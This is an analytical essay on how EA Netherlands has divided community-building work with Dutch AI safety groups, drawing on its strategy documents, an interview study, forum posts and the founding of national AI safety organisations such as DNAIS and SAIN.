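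When a commenter asked Herbert which list he preferred, he leaned towards the old one, largely because it had less jargon. He also sketched his own version, with sections on expanding our moral circle, prioritisation, a scientific mindset, openness and integrity. Under his version, people should take distant strangers, future generations and animals seriously, and follow arguments even when the conclusions threaten projects they care about. Someone could accept all of this and conclude that AI safety matters most, but the principles don't require that conclusion.

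### A more cause-neutral course

EAN's plans suggest the same. In *EA Netherlands*, Herbert and his then co-director, mariekedev (2026), reviewed the organisation's work in 2025 and announced a pilot of a new introductory curriculum that would be "more demanding, more cause-neutral" and more focused on skills. They did not say which causes the existing course favoured, so a more neutral one could cover AI less or more. The review also summarised part of an application for renewed funding from CEA, which favours a cause-neutral approach, so it is good evidence of what EAN intends to do but weaker evidence of what Herbert would choose if he had no funder to persuade.

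The course's content matters more now because the course reaches more people who are new to EA. After EAN started advertising heavily on Instagram, the share of newcomers who had heard of EA but never engaged with its ideas rose from 41% to 64%. If the course presented AI as the answer, many of them would accept that before comparing it with anything else.

University organisers raised a related problem after 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the University of Chicago group, had felt uncomfortable presenting 80,000 Hours as a source of general career advice to people finishing an introductory programme, because the organisation leaned so heavily towards AI. Neel Nanda thought the new arrangement was better, because an organisation with strong views about where its advice leads should say so. Jason, another commenter under Bowerman's post, replied that advisers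 can hold a view without pressing it on the people they advise, as most therapists do. EAN's plan is closer to Jason's model, but its graduates will still need advice on what to do next. If they took a neutral course and then received advice that led only to AI, Birnbaum's problem would return.

MacAskill has a different worry about neutrality. He supports the principles-first approach but fears that people use it as an excuse to keep the same causes. He compares EA with Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups in any industry but has recently backed mostly AI companies because it expects the highest returns there. By this standard, EAN's course is neutral if its participants can change their minds, which giving each cause equal time would not guarantee. The course could be neutral even if most of them ended up in AI safety.

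### The interview study

Some people who engage with EAN do move into AI safety. EAN commissioned Bath Social & Development Research to interview 24 people who had engaged with it over the previous three to four years. Twenty linked its activities to a clearer idea of what makes work impactful, and 18 linked it to concrete changes in their career or education. Herbert and mariekedev report "strong movement into AI safety" among these changes, but do not say how many of the 18 it involved. Over half of the interviewees had changed how they gave to charity.

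The interviews were "blindfolded", meaning the interviewers did not know which programme they were evaluating and did not prompt people about it. People asked directly how EAN changed their career may credit it out of politeness. In a blindfolded interview, they mention EAN only if they remember it and think it made a difference, so the 18 answers are more credible than 18 ticks on a feedback form.

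The interviews do not compare broad groups with dedicated ones, because everyone in the study had engaged with EAN and there was no matching set of interviews with people who had joined an AI safety group instead. Interest in AI also grew quickly during those years, so some of the 18 might have moved into AI safety without EAN. The proportion may not hold for the roughly 750 people whom EAN counts as actively involved, since Herbert and mariekedev do not explain how the researchers chose the 24. To find out which kind of group produces more AI safety workers, someone would have to follow similar people through both kinds, count how many were still in the field a few years later, and compare the costs.

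Even then, it would be hard to divide the credit. The review includes anonymised stories, which Herbert and mariekedev chose to show a range of paths rather than typical ones. In one, a mathematics graduate became an AI safety researcher. He completed specialist training and found an internship through an AI safety WhatsApp group, but said he probably wouldn't have made the switch without EAN's co-working space and community. In another, a marketing professional went from one of EAN's rationality workshops to the introductory course, and within months was helping to revive an AI safety group in Amsterdam. The broad and specialised parts of the network both contributed, and neither story shows what one would have achieved without the other.

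The interviews also revealed a tension between "small tent" and "big tent" approaches. Herbert and mariekedev say they take this tension seriously but do not define the terms, which effective altruists use in several ways. One commenter on Bowerman's announcement took a big tent to mean applying EA's methods to any charity, a small tent to mean longtermist causes, and a very small tent to mean AI alone. Another recalled that "big tent" had originally meant encouraging a wide range of views and presenting EA as a question. The tension is about AI safety only if the interviewees disagreed about causes. They may instead have disagreed about how committed people should be before they feel they belong.

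### Broad groups as a route into AI safety

The study is consistent with a concession Kuhan Jeyapragasan made in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, that many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to AI through EA. It doesn't refute his main argument, because a dedicated group might have recruited more such people. But his figures may not apply to the Netherlands, because they came from elite universities and EAN mostly serves working professionals, with a median age of 32. This older audience also weakens MacAskill's argument about timing, because an experienced lawyer or civil servant might need much less than the three years he allows a student.

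A commenter on Jeyapragasan's post had seen a lot of interest in AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, but little overlap between the people who came to AI safety events and EA events. If that is common, turning an EA group into an AI safety group would lose many of its members without necessarily attracting the people who come to AI safety events. Zach Groff, who works on AI and thinks it is probably the most pressing issue, made a similar point against 80,000 Hours' new strategy. He cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if EA had not focused on their top cause, and existential risk was not the top cause for most of them.

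Romain Barbe, who co-founded a French organisation that promotes effective giving, thought he would have been one of the people lost. He discovered EA through 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good, and would have skipped a website about AI. Years later, the largest share of his donations went to AI. His is a single case, but it shows how a broad group can end up helping AI safety through people an AI safety group would not have attracted.

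On the other side, cb, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, remembered their university's AI safety group as far more serious and intellectually alive than the EA group. The AI safety group attracted people who wanted to act on ideas, while the EA group attracted people who liked discussing them. Yet people with EA values or strong ties to EA led the AI safety group, at least at first. A dedicated group may therefore be better at getting people to work on AI safety but still depend on EA for its founders.

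EAN's interviewees gave another reason to be cautious about centring everything on one field. Some worried that the job market in EA's cause areas was becoming saturated, and the mathematics graduate had found few junior AI safety positions in the Netherlands. A group that steered all its members towards those positions might produce more applicants without many more researchers.

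## How has the work been divided between EA and AI safety groups in the Netherlands?

In the autumn of 2023, representatives of the Dutch AI safety groups began meeting as a national coordination forum. HenningB and Herbert (2023) announced it that November in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, explaining that the groups' earlier contact had been mostly sporadic and informal. Participants included groups of students and researchers from universities in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which supports such groups across Europe, also took part, as did the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the largest AI training runs. EAN was not listed as a participant, although its co-director helped write the announcement. Groups working on AI policy were also missing.

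### The field in 2023

The groups' main activity was AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course built around weekly discussions. Some also hosted hackathons, where participants try out small research projects. HenningB and Herbert asked the organisers how many people had taken part.

| City | Completed the course | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
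| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

The two totals can't be added, since some people may have done both. They also don't show how many people went on to work in the field. They probably understate the activity, because they leave out Eindhoven, whose group ran the course and hosted hackathons. A national WhatsApp community that began at a retreat in 2022 has 115 members.

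An online talk and live question session with OpenAI researchers, shown at four universities, drew over 1,500 people, far more than took a course. Jelle Donders, a dedicated organiser who founded the AI safety groups in Eindhoven and Tilburg, led the event, which was the sort of mass gathering that Herbert wanted more of from EA.

Local EA groups also did some of the teaching. The EA group in Tilburg ran the governance version of the course, and the Eindhoven AI safety group sent people there to take it, so the division between the two kinds of group was not very firm. Some of the dedicated AI safety groups were also very new. The one at the University of Amsterdam had started only that September, according to *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* (Stoop, 2024).

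The organisers had no trouble finding people for the introductory course. Their difficulty was what to offer afterwards, since there were few practical projects, few senior mentors and few jobs in the Netherlands or abroad. Volunteers ran many of the groups and had little time. Organisers also complained that groups didn't share opportunities with each other, that they lacked a common theory of how their work would reduce risk, and that the media treated catastrophic risk as a taboo. The forum settled on four priorities:

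1. Try three activities for people who had finished the course, such as a mentorship programme, by mid-2024.
2. Work out how to approach established academics by the end of March 2024.
3. Hold one national advocacy event with at least 200 attendees by mid-2024.
4. Find more people to do the organising.

Small working groups were supposed to deliver these. After the second meeting, it was clear that the members didn't have time for this work, which was the shortage described in the forum's fourth priority. HenningB and Herbert then expected the forum only to share information and discuss problems. The forum planned to meet regularly for two quarters and then judge whether the meetings were useful, but it is unclear whether it lasted that long. Herbert had posted no follow-up on the EA Forum by April 2026.

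### EAN's plan to build a research field

EAN was writing its 2024 strategy during the same months, and one of its main worries was similar to the forum's. Many of its members wanted to do good through their work, but it had few places to send them. *EA Netherlands' Annual Strategy for 2024* (Herbert and mariekedev, 2024) proposed "field building" as part of the answer, meaning finding and supporting young researchers in the Netherlands, particularly those working on global catastrophic risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. This plan was wider than AI safety field building but narrower than the field building in Herbert's 2023 portfolio, which covered all of EA.

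They reached the plan largely by elimination. Founding new organisations would have been ideal but was very hard. Two Dutch organisations already promoted effective giving well. The School for Moral Ambition was about to train people for more mainstream fields, such as alternative proteins and tobacco regulation, and the funders with whom EAN had the best relationships weren't prioritising those fields anyway. That left catastrophic risks. Nowhere in this reasoning did Herbert and mariekedev argue that AI, or catastrophic risk in general, mattered more than other causes. They asked what others had left undone and what someone would pay for. (The funders may of course have had views about importance, in which case EAN was partly adopting theirs.)

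The plan's wording has changed since Herbert posted it in June 2024. The original summary proposed a "global catastrophic risk field-building initiative", a phrase still in an audio version. The text now proposes a strategy for building fields of "EA-related research", though it still gives catastrophic risks as the likely focus. Herbert and mariekedev don't explain the edit, which makes the plan sound more cause-neutral without changing much of what EAN intended to do.

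EAN's theory of change, published a few weeks before the strategy, named three groups that EAN wanted to serve: people likely to be receptive to EA, organisers of local groups, and researchers and practitioners. AI safety came under the third. EAN would offer this group a co-working space, retreats, a conference and, eventually, fellowships, so that its members could contribute to EA and to "related fields such as AI safety". EAN thus regarded AI safety as a neighbouring field it could help, rather than a branch of its own work. It had also tried to help people switch careers, with little success, and moved the resources for this to field building once the School for Moral Ambition came along.

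Funding limited all of this work. When a reader asked about the emphasis on that year's conference in Utrecht, Herbert replied that he wasn't sure a conference was the best use of funds in the region. He thought the same amount could probably fund a talent development programme or a small think tank in the Netherlands for a year. But he said the choice always depended on both what looked good and "what can we actually get funding for". EAN had planned to ask Open Philanthropy to fund the research programme. By 2025 the programme was not among EAN's three objectives, which were to expand the introductory course, reach new audiences through events and commission an outside evaluation.

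Herbert and mariekedev mention in their review of 2025 that Aithos, an AI safety research organisation, grew out of EAN's 2024 retreat.

### The search for a national organisation

In January 2025 EAN published a volunteer-written guide to AI safety careers for people who wanted to stay in the Netherlands or elsewhere in the EU. Many effective altruists outside Britain and the United States were frustrated that most advice assumed they would move, according to Herbert, mariekedev and HenningB (2025), in *EA Netherlands' guide to AI safety careers*. The guide acknowledged that the most impactful jobs were often in the United States or Brussels, and focused on the skills and experience people could gain closer to home. An AI safety organisation might be expected to give this kind of specialist advice, but the Netherlands did not yet have a national one.

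Two months later ENAIS set out to create one. Its *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)* invited expressions of interest from people who might lead the new body, which would run courses, advise on careers, hold retreats and create policy fellowships. The director would also support existing research organisations and about nine local groups, now including ones in Nijmegen, Maastricht and Rotterdam. ENAIS had not secured funding. It hoped to offer between €45,000 and €78,000 for a full-time post, and might instead help a strong candidate raise funds independently.

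Gergő Gáspár, then the director of ENAIS, posted the notice under his Forum name, gergo. It also appears among Herbert's posts. Herbert signed it as co-director of EAN and was one of seven co-signers, along with people from BlueDot Impact (which trains people for AI safety work), the Existential Risk Observatory and several Dutch groups. His signature shows that he supported a separate national body for AI safety, but not that he came up with the idea or every detail of the plan.

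In the notice, ENAIS explained only that it was talking to funders about starting city and national groups around the world and wanted to know who might lead one. It didn't argue for keeping the new body separate from EAN. The tasks it listed do match the complaints of 2023, especially the lack of coordination and the gap after the introductory course. EAN was also in a poor position to take on those tasks. Its two co-directors each worked four days a week and together cost about €135,000 a year. A full-time AI safety director at the top of the proposed range would have increased that cost by more than half.

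*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, a Forum post about Europe as a whole, gives reasons that ENAIS left out. It credits EA's conferences, offices and networks with helping AI safety grow quickly. But organisers can't advertise an EA conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference, and an EA group swamped with AI topics may no longer seem cause-neutral. Both points apply to EAN, which was trying to recruit people who had never engaged with EA. Herbert may well have agreed with these points, but he hasn't given them as his reasons for signing.

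By October 2025, ENAIS had helped to start the Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS), according to *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025), which also lists Dennis Howell, ENAIS's head of operations, as a co-founder. DNAIS probably grew out of the plan for AIS Netherlands, since ENAIS was behind both and announced DNAIS only months after trying to establish AIS Netherlands. However, nobody involved has publicly said that they are the same project. EAN also lists DNAIS among the organisations that emerged from its community. The two accounts are compatible, but it is hard to say how much ENAIS and EAN each contributed.

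DNAIS launched in Amsterdam at an evening event it hosted with EAN and BlueDot Impact, which also included a talk on the geopolitics of AI and networking. Thirty-seven people had signed up on BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam* page. BlueDot recommended that newcomers first take its free course on the future of AI. Newcomers could therefore enter the field through an event EAN co-hosted without learning anything about effective altruism.

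### EAN as host

EAN also held three AI safety co-working days in 2025, with 44 attendances in total. It planned them as "wide bridge" events, its term for events that create enough contact between EA and another professional community for ideas to take hold there. Only 9% of attendees (about four people) were new to EA, against a target of at least 25%. At an event on women's empowerment, which EAN ran with organisations working on global health and women's economic position, 54% of the 26 attendees were new to EA. Herbert and mariekedev concluded that the AI safety days were valuable for coordinating people already in the field but did little for outreach.

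The 9% figure is the share of people who were new to EA, so it doesn't show how many were new to AI safety. It suggests that the two communities still overlapped heavily, at least among people willing to attend a day-long EAN event. An event run by a university AI safety group might have attracted different people.

The arrangement was similar at EAN's conference in Amsterdam that December, where EAN supplied the venue and the audience, and the AI safety groups supplied some of the expertise. Alexander Müller, from the Groningen group, and Andres Jimenez Nanhekhan, from DNAIS, led a workshop on how to run an AI safety initiative. EA Netherlands' *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th* (2025) lists 31 sessions, of which about six dealt with AI. That is just under a fifth, close to the share in Herbert's draft for Utrecht the year before. The other sessions covered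 topics ranging from insect sentience to nuclear weapons. Ricardo van Mildert put the programme together, so the mix of topics is better evidence about EAN than about Herbert.

Two people's careers show how this kind of support can work. One, a computer science graduate, volunteered with a local AI safety group that EAN had helped to create. She then went to EAN's national AI safety retreat, where a former member of the Dutch EA community whom EAN knew spoke about working on AI governance in the EU. The talk inspired her to apply for a competitive policy fellowship, which EAN did not run, and the fellowship led to a research job at a European organisation concerned with future generations.

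The other is the marketing professional who came to EA through a rationality workshop and went on to revive an AI safety group in Amsterdam. She now co-directs the group, has organised courses on both technical safety and governance, and has built a team of volunteers. She might never have answered an advertisement for an AI safety course herself. Her case also shows that local groups can be fragile, since this one had to be revived.

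EAN chose both cases, in a text drawn from a grant application, and had good reason to pick people for whom it had made a visible difference. The two cases cannot show how often a broad organisation first leads someone towards AI safety.

### Two national bodies

In 2026 a second national organisation emerged from the student groups. In February, Müller wrote in *CV Alexander Muller* that he co-directed the Groningen group, which had about 20 team members and a community of 300, and that he was working towards a national organisation. Later that year he was directing it as Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), which has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. On his website he calls it "the national AI safety organization". More than 100 students have taken its course on AI safety, ethics and society. It also has a research programme with four experienced supervisors, the kind of follow-up that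 the 2023 forum had wanted but lacked the people to provide.

Müller lists DNAIS among SAIN's collaborators, so the two are separate. The listing is also the best evidence that DNAIS was still active in 2026. It is less clear how they share the national role. Both could claim the coordinating job described in ENAIS's notice, and SAIN's chapters cover only some of the cities where AI safety groups have operated.

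SAIN still looks for staff through EA. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised SAIN vacancies for a part-time community manager and a part-time events lead in Amsterdam, and for someone to teach SAIN's course in Utrecht. The board listed the community manager role under both AI safety and building effective altruism, and the teaching role under AI safety alone. These labels come from the board, so they aren't evidence that SAIN sees itself as an EA organisation. The dedicated groups have their own courses and leaders, but the advertisements show that they still recruit from the EA community.

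Herbert has never published a rule for who should do what, so any division of labour has to be inferred from these events. EAN seems to bring in people who may care about any cause and give them places to meet, while the AI safety groups teach the subject, supervise research and increasingly coordinate themselves. EAN has departed from this division several times, with the careers guide, the retreats and the group it incubated. No national AI safety body existed to do the work for the careers guide, and perhaps none did in the other cases. This looks more like filling gaps than following a principle. It fits the 2024 strategy, in which EAN chose its field-building plan by looking at what other organisations and funders were not covering.

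The inference would be stronger if EAN had turned down money for AI safety work to leave it to others. It came closer to doing the opposite in 2024, when it planned to seek funding for a research programme focused on catastrophic risks. With a larger budget, EAN might have built much of the Dutch AI safety field itself.
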